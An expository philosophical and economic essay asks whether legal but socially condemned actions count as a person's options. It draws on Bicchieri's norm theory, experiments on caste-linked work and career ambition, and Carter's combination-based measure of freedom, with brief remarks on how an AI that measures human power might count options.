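# Social norms and the options a person realistically has

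## Is a legal, possible but condemned action an option?

Social norms are informal rules about how the members of a group ought to behave. They cover matters as small as queuing and as large as whom a woman may marry or what work she may do. Someone who breaks a norm may face a sanction, which is anything others do to her because of the breach, from frowning to violence. Condemned actions, of which there are many, are legal and physically possible, but anyone who performs them can expect sanctions.

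Philosophers and economists who try to measure a person's freedom, and lately some AI researchers who try to measure her power, often start from her options. An option is an action, or a sequence of actions and results, that counts as available to a person under a given measure. Her option set is all the options she has at a given time under that measure. Two observers can therefore agree on every fact of a woman's life, including what her neighbours would do if she cut her hair, and still credit her with different option sets because only one of them counts condemned actions. That observer will see her as freer than the other does.

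A physically impossible action is clearly not an option. If somebody locks you in your house, you cannot leave, however much you are willing to suffer. Legal prohibition mostly works differently. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised June 2026) points out that many laws do not physically stop anyone. They deter people by threatening punishment. Social condemnation also works by threat, but neighbours and relatives carry it out without a trial or fixed penalties, and sometimes they do not carry it out at all.

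This likeness between law and condemnation is a problem for anyone who counts legal bans, but not social norms, as limits on freedom. A parking fine harms a person far less than losing her family does, so if the fine is enough to take an option away, it is hard to see why losing her family is not. If neither takes an option away, then most of the criminal law does not reduce the freedom of the people who obey it. Frye (2017), in *The Sociality of Freedom*, a dissertation in political theory, argues that ideals of freedom have to refer to informal norms and practices as well as to political and legal institutions. Frye (2018), in *Freedom without law*, considers the claim that freedom requires law because law is part of what freedom consists in, and replies that the same argument applies to social norms.

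Counting options by what is available to people has practical uses, but it can mislead. *Social norms, contractualism and public policy* (2022), an essay from the London School of Economics, reports that in HIV prevention social norms profoundly affect what people can make of the options a policy gives them. *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, describes campaigns in African countries that handed out free condoms while new infections kept rising. She argues that free condoms do little where men share an idea of masculinity that glorifies promiscuity and will not use condoms at home for fear of revealing that they have other women. Every one of those households would still count as having gained an option, because the condoms were available.

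Counting a person's options correctly matters more when an AI system acts on the count. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI system designed to increase human power, which they measure by how many possible goals people could attain and how reliably. The system does not try to infer what people actually want. It uses a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have, and favours actions that raise measured power over the long run, with most weight on the people who have least. Norms enter through the model of behaviour. In an earlier version, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, let norms shape both what a person believes others will do and what she does out of habit. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.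 If such a system miscounted a woman's options, it would change her circumstances to raise the wrong number, whereas a statistician who made the same mistake would only publish it.

### What makes a rule a social norm

People use the word "norm" for what is usual, what is right and what is written down, and these don't all affect a person's options in the same way. The most developed definition is in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It covers rules for situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people in that population meet two conditions.

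1. Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. Each of them prefers to conform to R in such situations, on condition that she has two expectations:
   - an empirical expectation, which is the belief that enough people in the population do conform;
   - a normative expectation, which is the belief that enough people expect her to conform. For some people this is sufficient. Others need a stronger version, in which those who expect her to conform also want her to, and may punish or reward her.

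The normative expectation has to concern an obligation. A woman's friends may think she ought to lose weight, but they mean only that it would be good for her, and they would not consider punishing her if she didn't.

Here, a person "prefers" what she would choose, all things considered, whether or not she likes it. Bicchieri gives the example of someone who adores chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. In the same sense, a mother may prefer to beat her child in front of the neighbours, though she hates doing it, because she believes they would otherwise look down on her. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction, so it doesn't imply that people work through these conditions in their heads. She thinks they often follow norms automatically. An appendix to her book turns the conditional preference into a utility function.

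Under this definition, a norm can also exist without being followed. It exists if enough people would conform given the right expectations, and it is followed when enough people have those expectations and therefore conform. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, had norms of sharing and of repaying gifts, but went to great lengths to avoid situations where those norms applied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and they hunted alone and in secret. An observer would rarely have seen anyone obey or break the norms, although they shaped much of what the Ik did. Prohibitions can be just as hard to observe. If no woman in a village takes a certain job, we can't tell from this alone whether the village forbids it or nobody wants it. We have to ask people what they believe about each other.

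Ten years later Bicchieri defined a social norm more briefly, as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it and think they ought to follow it. The reference network is the set of people who matter to someone in a particular decision, and they need not live nearby. Her example is a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter over the family's honour. He cared about the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village, and his Italian neighbours and co-workers were not part of his reference network for that decision. The shorter definition also omits gains from cooperation. This seems an improvement, since many norms that confine people, such as those behind child marriage, do not obviously solve any problem of cooperation.

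Jon Elster, whom Lawless quotes in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, instead defines social norms as shared rules that people's approval and disapproval partly sustain. The two definitions mostly cover the same rules. They seem to differ when people have privately stopped disapproving of something but each believes that the others still disapprove. Bicchieri's conditions can still hold in full, because they concern what people believe about others, but the disapproval that Elster's definition relies on is gone. Bicchieri's definition is more useful for a person wondering whether to break the rule, because what weighs on her is what she believes her neighbours will do.

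### Laws, conventions, habits and convictions

People keep to a pattern of behaviour for several other reasons, and a measure that lumps these together will give wrong results. The test for each is what the person would do if others stopped behaving that way, or stopped minding when someone didn't.

Unlike a law, a social norm needs no official wording or formal sanctions. People can also tolerate what the law prohibits. Bicchieri describes a society where bribing public officers is illegal but widespread and tolerated, which is the reverse of the legal but condemned actions considered here. Valentini (2024), in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, observes that legal and social rules both give other people the standing to blame and criticise whoever breaks them. For example, people in a British queue are entitled to complain when somebody skips it.

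People follow a convention mainly because they want to do what others do. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because drivers wanted to be on the same side as everyone else. Breaking a convention like this directly harms the person who does it, since a driver on the wrong side can crash even if nobody disapproves. The penalty for breaking a social norm comes instead from other people who decide to impose it. They have to, because people can often gain by breaking the norm.

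A shared habit does not depend on what other people do. Everyone in a city may put up an umbrella when it rains and expect everyone else to, but a person who saw the others getting wet would still keep hers up to stay dry. Personal moral conviction is also independent of what others do. Someone who keeps the Jewish dietary laws because she believes she must will keep them whether or not other Jews do.

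Which of these labels fits a behaviour depends on the group and on the person. Bicchieri notes that an informal Friday dress code is only a fashion for office staff, while a Los Angeles gang's dress code is a norm that its members enforce with punishment. The same rule can also be a norm for one member of a group and a conviction for another. One woman may turn down a job because she thinks the work is wrong, and another because her neighbours would stop speaking to her. Employment figures don't distinguish the two, but only the second woman is avoiding a sanction, so her case is the one that raises the question of whether the job was an option.

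### Mina's four jobs

Any measure of a person's options can be applied to this simple invented case. Mina can take any of four jobs. She has the skills, the employers would hire her, and the law permits all four. Her village approves of jobs A and B and condemns jobs C and D.

A year later Mina will want one of three things: a loan from her neighbours, a place in the family house, or a life on her own. If she has taken job A or B, she can have whichever she wants. If she has taken C or D, the village shuns her with probability one half. If it does, the neighbours refuse her the loan and the family refuses her the place, so she can only live on her own. Otherwise, all three options remain open to her.

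| Job | Loan from neighbours | Place in the family house | Life on her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | open | open | open |
| B (approved) | open | open | open |
| C (condemned) | open unless the village shuns her | open unless the village shuns her | open |
| D (condemned) | open unless the village shuns her | open unless the village shuns her | open |

Four jobs and three later lives make twelve combinations. Mina can be certain of the six that include an approved job. She can also be certain of the two that combine a condemned job with a life on her own, since shunning does not affect them. The other four depend on what the village does. The loan and the place in the house are either both available to her or both unavailable. If she has taken job C, for example, her neighbours cannot turn her away while her family takes her in.

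In real villages, sanctions vary in severity, and Bicchieri remarks that the more people disagree about which sanctions are appropriate, the less certain anyone can be of how severe or how likely they are. Mina's coin toss leaves out this variation and uncertainty, as well as whether she shares the village's opinion of jobs C and D.

### Four possible answers

On one view, Mina can choose between four jobs, because nothing prevents her from turning up for work at any of them. This view derives from Thomas Hobbes, and the libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner is a modern defender of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something only if it is physically impossible for her to do it. A robber who demands your money or your life has not made it impossible for you to refuse, so on this view he restricts your freedom only when he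 carries out the threat. Steiner's reason is that treating expected penalties as constraints requires considering what the person wants. Defenders of this kind of freedom want to leave desires out, because otherwise a slave who has learned to be content would count as free. The view has the odd result that Mina has the same four options on the day she chooses, whether her village has fierce norms or none. An assistant that considered only the number of options would see no benefit in making the shunning less likely.

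Someone else may answer that Mina has two options. People who would face ruin for doing something commonly say that they had no choice, and a theorist who thinks bad consequences can limit freedom as barriers do can accept this literally. Condemned actions then do not count as options, or at least not when the sanction is grave. But the theorist has to say how grave it must be, and an even chance of losing one's family and neighbours is hard to place on either side of any threshold. Mina may also take job C anyway, in which case a measure that counted only A and B implies that she did something that was never among her options. An assistant using this count would have no reason to help her apply for C. It might have a reason to try to change the villagers' minds, if its model of the village allowed for that possibility.

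The condemned jobs could also be counted at a discount, as more than nothing but less than A or B. The discount would depend on the sanction cost, which is what Mina expects to lose, given how likely the sanction is and how much it would hurt her. Some theorists of freedom already hold that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how probable it is that others would constrain her if she tried to act. But there is no settled way to set the discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists comparing the unfreedom of an impossible action with that of a costly or punishable one among the unsettled problems of measurement, and theorists differ in how optimistic they are about solving it. An assistant using a discount would give some value to every reduction in Mina's risk, but how much would depend on a number that somebody had to choose.

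Finally, one can deny that jobs are the right things to count. The philosopher Ian Carter accepts that a law against an action leaves a person free to perform it, but he points out that she can no longer both perform it and do whatever the punishment would prevent. Likewise, Mina can take job C, but she may be unable to combine it with a loan or a place in the family house. A freedom to do two or more things together or in sequence is a conjunctive freedom, and a person can lack it even if she has each part separately. Counting combinations explains how a norm can confine Mina without barring her from any single job, which counting her four jobs could not do. It does not remove the discount, however, because four of her twelve combinations exist only if the village does not penalize her, and someone still has to decide how much an even chance of a combination is worth.

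## How a social norm puts a price on an action

Economists who model social norms mostly assume that a person can still take an action the norm condemns, but that she gets less out of it. A researcher can then compare the size of her reluctance with a wage or a sum of money. On this approach, Mina can take job C, and the question is how much better than job A it would have to be for her to take it. Anyone who wants to give condemned jobs less weight when counting a person's options needs a number like this.

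### Bicchieri's utility function

Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, writes the utility of a person i as her material payoff minus a penalty for any breach of the norm:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max { πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0 }

- s is what everybody in the situation does, and πᵢ(s) is what i gets from it in material terms, such as money.
- j is the person who breaks the norm, either i herself or someone else.
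- s₋ⱼ is what everyone except j does, and Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of j, given what the others do.
- m is anyone other than j. The expression in braces is what m would have received if j had complied, minus what m in fact receives, or zero if m lost nothing. The maximum picks out the person who lost most.
- kᵢ is i's sensitivity to the norm, which is zero or more.

Bicchieri's full formula has another maximum, for outcomes in which the norm applies to several players, but it drops out in all her examples. Someone who is sensitive to a norm in her sense dislikes being the victim of a breach as well as committing one, so i incurs a penalty even when j, the player who breaches the norm, is someone else.

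Suppose one person decides how to split ten units of money with another, and the norm is to split equally. If she complies, each gets five. If she keeps eight, the other person gets two, three less than under the norm. Her utility is then 8 − 3k, where k is the utility she loses for each unit he falls short. She complies when 8 − 3k is less than 5, that is, when k exceeds 1. With a k of 1.5, keeping eight gives her a utility of 3.5, as if someone had fined her 4.5 units.

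The threshold stays the same however much she takes. If she keeps x units, with x above five, she gains x − 5 over the equal split and loses k(x − 5) for breaking the norm. She therefore does best to keep all ten if her k is below 1, and five if it is above 1. Someone who takes six and feels a little bad about it doesn't fit the formula, unless her k grows with the size of the breach.

Keeping eight stays in her set of actions however large k is. With a k of 100, it has a utility of −292, but she can still do it. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) opens by reporting research in which norms restrict a person's action set as well as drive her preferences. But the functions it then sets out change only her preferences. So anyone using the formula to decide whether a condemned action is an option has to add a rule, such as a level of utility below which an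 action no longer counts.

Bicchieri notes that k is unique only up to a positive factor that depends on the players' payoffs, so a k of 2 may not express the same strength of feeling in two different situations. A more serious problem for the present question is that the penalty depends on material harm to other people. If Mina takes job C, her neighbours may earn no less than before. In that case the expression in braces is zero, and the formula predicts that she will choose as though her village had no norm about jobs. The formula works well for norms of fairness and cooperation, which Bicchieri designed it for, but badly for norms about hair, dress or women's work, because breaking them may leave nobody poorer.

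Models of social identity handle those norms better. Bicchieri and Sontuoso review one by Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2010), in which a person loses utility both by departing from what she would privately like to do and by departing from what her social group prescribes. The best she can do is a weighted average:

x* = (1 − w) · x₀ + w · x꜀

Here x₀ is the action she privately prefers, x꜀ is the prescribed one, and w is the weight she puts on conforming, which rises with the strength of her attachment to the group. If a woman would like her hair 10 centimetres long, her group prescribes 50, and w is 0.75, she wears it at 40. The norm can change her choice even if no one else loses anything. But the weight combines every reason she might have for conforming, from loyalty to fear, and someone deciding whether to help her would want to know which reason applied.

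### When others break the rule too

Under Bicchieri's definition, people prefer to conform to a social norm only if they expect certain things of others, so what a person loses by breaking the norm should depend on those expectations. She illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets 4. Without a norm, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

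If both players have a k of 2, the value of exploiting a cooperator falls from 4 to 0, and the value of being exploited falls from 0 to −4. Neither player would then leave mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and which one they reach depends on what they expect. On these payoffs, a player should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above five in seven. (Bicchieri gives the threshold as one half, but it approaches that value only as k becomes very large.) A later version of the model, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, removes the penalty entirely when a person does not believe that the others will follow some rule.

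Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested what happens when the two kinds of expectation conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Before the dictators chose, the experimenters told some of them what most earlier players had done, which was either generous or selfish. They told others what most earlier players had said people ought to do, and told further groups both. When the two messages agreed, both changed what the dictators expected and what they gave. When the messages conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference.

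This suggests that a norm influences people much less once they see others ignoring it, even if everyone still says they believe in it. But the recipient in a dictator game cannot punish anybody, so the experiment measures how strongly a norm influences people who face no punishment for breaking it. A villager who learns that three women have taken job C also learns something about how the village treated them. If it shunned all three, the news would be unlikely to encourage her to become the fourth. She may also be wrong about what the others think.

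The chance of being found out also matters. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010, also surveyed by Bicchieri and Sontuoso) used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers could choose a $5–$5 split, an $8–$2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most players believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders could see that they had done so. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an $8–$2 split had come from it, proposers most often chose the $8–$2 split directly. Their idea of fairness was the same in both conditions, but in the second they could breach it without responders being sure that they had.

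### What a sanction costs, and whom it costs most

For a single sanction, a person's sanction cost is

C = p × L

where p is the probability of the sanction and L is the loss it would cause her. If Mina values the loan and the place in the family house together at 100 units, an even chance of being shunned costs her 50, and job C has to be better than job A by more than 50 before it is worth taking. Where a breach may bring several sanctions, their expected costs add up.

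The largest part of the penalty for breaking a norm is often the loss of other people's cooperation. Bicchieri, drawing on Gerry Mackie's work on footbinding in China, describes how the community would have ostracised a family that left its daughters' feet unbound, and how nobody would have considered the girls suitable wives. Similarly, in a model the economist George Akerlof published in 1980, employees refuse to train newcomers who undercut the going wage, because anyone who helped them would lose her reputation among her colleagues. The employer can therefore hire the newcomers but can't get them trained.

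Gossip does little harm in itself and matters mainly because it makes every other sanction more probable. Once forty people know about a breach that one neighbour saw, any of them can withhold a favour or a marriage offer. Ridicule hurts directly, and how much depends on whether the person respects those who are laughing. Violence is rarer, but L can be so large that even a small p deters people. Bicchieri gives the example of Corsican men who adopt norms of revenge because they fear punishment if they don't, though they may find those norms oppressive and outdated.

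Guilt and shame also belong in the sum, although no one else imposes guilt. Secrecy doesn't reduce guilt, because the person always knows what she did, so for guilt p is close to 1. This matters to anyone trying to help, because moving to a city where nobody knows her may free a woman from gossip without reducing her guilt.

Multiplying p by L also hides the fact that Mina will lose either 100 units or nothing, and a woman with savings can get through losing 100 in a way that a woman without them can't. This is one reason the same norm hurts a poor person more. Suppose the village withdraws help worth 10 units a month from two women, one of whom has 20 to live on and the other 200. If utility grows with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, the poorer woman's loss is more than thirteen times as large. She is also more likely to need the help that the village can withdraw. *Does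 Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (Oh, 2021) notes that networks are important to people's livelihoods in rural Odisha, in eastern India. Someone who relies on relatives and neighbours for loans and insurance has more to lose by offending them than someone with a bank account and an insurance policy.

Dependence also makes sanctions harder to bear, even when money is not short. A wife in a rich household may have no income in her own name, and the people who would punish her may own the house she sleeps in. She cannot easily leave, so they can keep punishing her for as long as they like. Bicchieri adds that whoever speaks out or rebels first against an oppressive norm risks huge losses, while any freedom that follows is a public good that everyone else enjoys. The people who would gain most from a norm's collapse are therefore often the least able to take the risk of starting it.

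### Who punishes, and how

Punishing people is also risky. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper may be insulted or punched, while everyone else in the queue benefits whether or not they helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls this a second-order public goods problem, and considers the reply that further norms require people to punish. But someone then has to enforce those norms too, which raises the same problem again. Sanctions generally work best in small groups whose members know each other, meet repeatedly and can easily watch one another. Passers-by are therefore likely to punish rarely, and relatives and neighbours more often.

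Field experiments support the first expectation. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm Enforcement in the City*, had actors break norms in front of passengers at the main subway station in Athens, by littering and by blocking people who were walking on the escalators. The station was so busy that passengers could not expect to meet the offender again. A minority of passengers objected, men more often than women. Passengers were much less likely to react to littering than to blocking the escalator, although the norm against littering was better known.

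Bystanders who see someone break a norm may punish that person by confronting them or by withholding help. In *Direct and Indirect Punishment Among Strangers in the Field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) observed both kinds of punishment and found that people confronted offenders less when they could withhold help instead. In a further experiment, published in 2016, the same researchers found that strangers did not punish serious breaches more than minor ones, and that worries about retaliation grew with the severity of the breach. Strangers who behave this way would penalize a large breach about as much as a small one.

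Most of the norms that restrict people's lives are enforced by people they know, and the best evidence on this kind of enforcement comes from diaries. *Direct and Indirect Punishment of Norm Violations in Daily Life* (Molho et al., 2020) collected 1,507 reports of breaches from 257 people, who described what happened and how they responded. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power, or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip if the breach was severe, or if they had less power, valued the offender less, or felt disgust.

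A dependent person therefore faces open punishment from the people who hold power over her, while a powerful person is more likely to be talked about behind his back. The diaries also cast doubt on measuring sanctions by watching for confrontations, because the responses to the worst breaches tend to be the least visible. The offender may notice only that she wasn't invited to something.

People can also respond to a breach by compensating the victim instead of punishing the offender. In an experiment by Chavez and Bicchieri (2013), third parties who could adjust the payoffs of an ultimatum game tended to compensate the victims of unfair divisions, and were willing to punish the offenders when they could not compensate. Compensation requires a victim, and Mina's breach has none, so villagers who want to uphold the norm can either punish her or let it go.

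### What people give up to comply

If breaking a norm brings a penalty, people should be willing to give something up to avoid it. Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais (2017), in *'Acting Wife'*, tested this among newly admitted students at an elite American business school. The students filled in a questionnaire about the jobs they wanted, which the careers centre would use to place them in internships. The researchers led a random selection of students to believe that classmates would see their answers. Single women answered much as other women did when they thought their answers were private, but when they expected classmates to see them, they asked for lower salaries and said they were less willing to travel and work long hours. In an earlier version of the paper, Pallais puts the drop in desired salary at about $18,000.

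Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation is that single women did not want to look ambitious to potential husbands. A second experiment and evidence from outside the experiments both support this. In the second experiment, single women were much less likely to choose career-focused jobs when male classmates, especially single men, would see their choices. Outside the experiments, unmarried women did as well as married women on exams and problem sets, which classmates couldn't see, but had lower class participation grades. Almost three-quarters of single women reported avoiding activities they thought would help their careers because they didn't want to look ambitious.

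Although no one at the school had to punish these women, the possibility of losing men's interest seems to have changed what ambitious people in a rich country told an office that was trying to find them work. But the result may be fragile. FORRT's *'Acting Wife'* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a single attempt to repeat the study, by Parsons and colleagues in 2021, which found no significant effect (F(1,126) = 0.017, p = 0.898). One null result doesn't refute the original, but the $18,000 figure is not strong evidence on its own.

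Breaking a norm can also be painful when people have almost nothing to fear from anyone. Milgram and Sabini (1978), in *On Maintaining Urban Norms*, sent students into the New York subway to ask seated passengers for their seats without giving a reason. About 68 per cent of the passengers gave up their seat or moved over to make room. The students found the request extremely hard to make, even though it was legal, it usually worked, and they would never see the passengers again. Milgram tried it himself and later recalled that at first he could not get the words out.

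If L includes only what other people do, p × L leaves out almost all of that burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects to models in which people comply only to avoid sanctions, because people often follow norms even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. One explanation is that they have internalized the norm and would feel guilty about breaking it. Another, which Bicchieri favours, is that people follow a familiar rule by default until the burden of following it is clearly too great. Neither explanation quite fits the subway students, who felt awful even though they had decided to break the rule for a research project they had agreed to.

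The clearest measurements of such a price come from an experiment on caste that Oh ran in Odisha in 2018 and 2019. Castes in India have historical links to occupations, and these extend to simple chores. In Oh's preliminary surveys, 72 per cent of respondents linked washing clothes to the Dhoba caste, 97 per cent linked mending leather shoes to the Mochi, and 84 per cent linked sweeping latrines to the Hadi. Oh paired each task with a similar one that had no such link: washing clothes with washing farm tools, mending leather shoes with mending grass mats, and sweeping latrines with sweeping animal sheds.

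She then offered one-day jobs to 630 male labourers from seven castes. Every job lasted five hours, paid 300 rupees and consisted mostly of making paper bags. The offers differed only in an extra task, which the worker would do in private for between ten minutes and an hour and a half. Each man accepted or declined every offer on a list. Oh then drew one offer at random and carried out his decision on it, which gave him a reason to answer truthfully. Work was scarce at the time, and the men reported finding only about two days of paid work in the previous week.

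The men were about as likely to accept a task that belonged to their own caste as its neutral counterpart. Acceptance was 23 percentage points lower than for the counterpart when the task belonged to a higher-ranking caste, and 51 points lower when it belonged to a lower-ranking one. Acceptance depended much more on whether a job included a task tied to another caste than on how long the task took, which suggests that the men were avoiding a breach of the norm rather than the work itself. 85 per cent of them turned down at least one job because of such a task.

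Oh also told workers in some villages that their choices would come up at a public meeting, and promised workers in other villages that nearly all their choices would stay private. This made no difference to what they chose. When asked why they had refused, half of the refusers gave only reasons to do with their identity, such as feeling ashamed or thinking the task was for lower castes. A quarter mentioned both their identity and other people's reactions, and 7 per cent mentioned only other people's reactions. Oh concludes that workers were mostly protecting their own sense of who they were.

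That conclusion seems right for many of them, but the workers may not have trusted the promise of privacy. Also, a man who would refuse out of conviction will refuse in public as well, so the experiment cannot rule out that he also fears his neighbours. On the question of trust, Oh cites a study by Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) in the same region, in which a similar promise made labourers more willing to accept work below the going wage. Apparently, the norm against undercutting wages depended on the neighbours knowing, while the norms about caste tasks mostly did not.

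To find out how much money would change the refusers' minds, Oh hired another 106 men to make paper bags and, once they had started, offered them bonuses of up to 3,000 rupees to switch temporarily to another task. The largest bonus was ten times the daily wage and nearly a month's earnings in that season. Even for that amount, 43 per cent refused to spend ten minutes on a task tied to another caste, compared with 15 per cent for the neutral counterparts. These figures come from a working paper, but the abstract of the published version, *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (Oh, 2023), also reports that workers forgo large payments even when they decide in private.

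Most of the remaining men would switch for a bonus of 30 rupees or less, and only about a fifth of the sample had a price between 30 and 3,000 rupees. One labourer would therefore wash clothes for ten minutes for a small bonus, while another, sometimes from the same caste, would not consider it. An average price would describe almost nobody, so a measure of options that discounted these jobs by the average would understate what the first man could readily do and overstate what the second would consider.

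A cost model can still describe the men who refused every offer, but it has to give them either a cost above 3,000 rupees for ten minutes, with no indication of how far above, or a k so large that no wage on offer could outweigh it. This description is consistent, but it may be wrong about how these men decide. Oh cites a model by Bénabou and Tirole (2011) in which people judge their own character by what they remember doing, including what they remember considering. Even calculating what they would gain by breaking a norm then counts against them, so they refuse to calculate it. A man who decides this way turns down 3,000 rupees without comparing it to a price, and he might well turn down 30,000 too.

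## Negative freedom: prevention, threats and lost combinations

The labourers in Odisha who turned down ten times the daily wage could have done the task, and nobody would have stopped them. Many philosophers understand freedom as the absence of obstacles that other people create, which they call negative freedom. The strictest of them count an obstacle only if it makes an action physically impossible. On that view, the men's reluctance did not affect how free they were, and Mina has all four jobs as options.

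Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces the view to Hobbes, who defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Because fear is internal, Hobbes concluded that people who obey the law out of fear were at liberty to disobey it. Steiner agrees and adds that offers don't diminish liberty either.

Steiner argues that threats and offers work in the same way. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates this with a parking space. Someone who wants to keep a driver out of the space can threaten her with a $10 fine or offer her $10,000 to park elsewhere. Both work by changing which alternative she prefers, and the offer will normally be much more effective. If the threat took away her freedom to park there, so would the offer. But hardly anyone who thinks of freedom as the absence of obstacles would say that a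 generous offer makes a driver unfree. Carter therefore agrees with Steiner about single actions, even in hard cases. On this view, if my neighbour opens his garden door and credibly threatens to kill me if I walk through it, I am still free to walk through it.

### Keeping the wallet and staying unhurt

The philosophers J. P. Day, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept that only physical prevention removes freedom, but argue that most threats do prevent something. Garnett illustrates their reasoning with an example. I may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but if they are far away in opposite directions, I am not free to do both. A list of the single actions I am free to do would not show this limit.

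Suppose a mugger will stab you unless you hand over your wallet. You are free to keep the wallet, and you are free to stay unhurt by handing it over, but you can't do both. You also can't keep the wallet and then do anything a stabbed person can't do. The mugger has made these combinations physically impossible, so even someone who accepts Hobbes's definition of freedom should agree that you have lost some of it.

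According to Carter, you would lose the same combinations if the mugger had said nothing. You lose them because he would stab you if you kept the wallet, and the threat is only how you find out. This matters for social norms because neighbours seldom announce what they will do. If Mina's family would turn her away for taking job C, then on the day she chooses she already lacks the combination of job C and a place in the family house, whether or not anyone has mentioned it and whether or not she wants the job.

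Thinking in combinations also distinguishes threats from offers, which Steiner's argument did not. The driver offered $10,000 can still do everything she could before, and can now also park elsewhere and be $10,000 richer. The fine only takes away the combination of parking in the space and keeping her $10.

To turn this into a measure, Carter distinguishes a specific freedom, the freedom to do one particular thing, from overall freedom, or how free a person is altogether. Suppose one person can do any one of x, y and z but no more than one, while another can do any combination of them. Both have the same three specific freedoms, but the first has three available sets of actions, each containing one action, and the second has seven, because she can also do any two or all three.

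Carter's measure of freedom includes probability because freedom concerns what a person could do later, and what others will do is uncertain. Someone whom others are 99 per cent certain to stop is less free than someone whom they are 1 per cent certain to stop. Carter takes every set of actions that could in theory go together, weights each one by the probability that somebody would make it impossible if the person tried it, and adds up the results. He calls the total her expected preclusion, and the higher it is, the less free she is. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, instead describes overall freedom in terms of what a person can do, as a set of probability-weighted sets of liberties that she can exercise together.

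### Counting for Mina

Eight of Mina's twelve combinations are secure, and she loses the other four if the village shuns her. With an even chance of shunning, her expected preclusion is 4 × ½ = 2, so her expected number of combinations is 12 − 2 = 10. This is an average, and she will actually have either twelve or eight.

| What the village would do if she took job C or D | Combinations she can expect |
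|---|---|
| nothing | 12 |
| shun her with probability one half | 10 |
| shun her for certain | 8 |
| physically stop her from getting to work | 6 |

Striking the condemned jobs off the list gives the same number as the last row, so it treats shunning as though it were a roadblock. According to Carter, physical prevention removes every set that contains a given action, while a threat removes only some of those sets. Even if the village is certain to shun Mina for taking job C, she can still combine that job with a life on her own, which a woman already planning to leave might want.

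An observer can measure how much the norm against job C reduces Mina's freedom by counting the combinations she loses, without deciding how bad shunning must be before job C stops being an option. Job C is open to her in every row except the last. The norm removes two combinations in one village and four in another. The probabilities are conditional on her trying, so a woman who would never consider job C has the same count as one who longs for it.

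The result also depends on how we list the options, even in a case as small as Mina's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes how to tell actions apart, count them and weight them among the unsolved problems of measuring freedom. If we split "a life on her own" into living alone in the village and living alone in the city, Mina has sixteen combinations, and she keeps twelve if shunning is certain. That is three-quarters of her combinations instead of two-thirds, though nothing in the village has changed.

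A plain count also doesn't reflect that losing her family is worse for Mina than losing a loan. According to Boccacci, Kramer uses "evaluative multipliers" to give important freedoms more weight, whereas Steiner and Carter leave such evaluations out. If each combination with a place in the family house counted double, Mina's total would be sixteen, and certain shunning would reduce it to ten. Somebody would again have to choose a number, although it would now represent how important a freedom is rather than how much a sanction hurts.

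### Sanctions that close nothing

Suppose Mina's neighbours despise any woman who takes job C, but they would still lend her money and her family would still take her in. Or suppose nobody else minds, but she would feel guilty for years. In both cases she has all twelve combinations, just as she would if the village had no such norm.

Carter sees this consequence and accepts it. His example is a priest who controls a believer's behaviour by threatening eternal damnation. If nobody in this world would treat the believer differently after he sinned, nobody would prevent him from doing anything, so the priest has power over him without making him unfree. Carter calls such sanctions "purely symbolic" and thinks they are rare. Most stigma has practical consequences. A church that expels someone may not use force against him, but its members are likely to stop cooperating with him, and over the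 years he becomes unable to do many things that depended on them. The chain of events is longer than in a mugging, so it is less certain, but the probabilities in the count can allow for that.

This defence works well for villages like Mina's, where contempt and the loss of help usually come together. It works less well for the evidence on how norms affect people when nobody is watching. Hardly any combination was closed to the labourers in Odisha or to Milgram's students in the subway, but they still balked. To defend the count, one has to say that they were free to act but very unwilling to. I think this is the right description of guilt, because otherwise a person could become freer by ceasing to care. It is less convincing for contempt, which is something other people do to her.

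Contempt would count as reducing her freedom if the list of combinations included more detailed ones, such as taking job C and being greeted warmly on the way to work. But then almost any reaction from other people would remove some combination, and the count would depend on how much detail the observer put in the list. One could instead ask whether the contempt is so painful that job C is no longer reasonable to expect of her, but this approach was meant to avoid asking how burdensome an option is.

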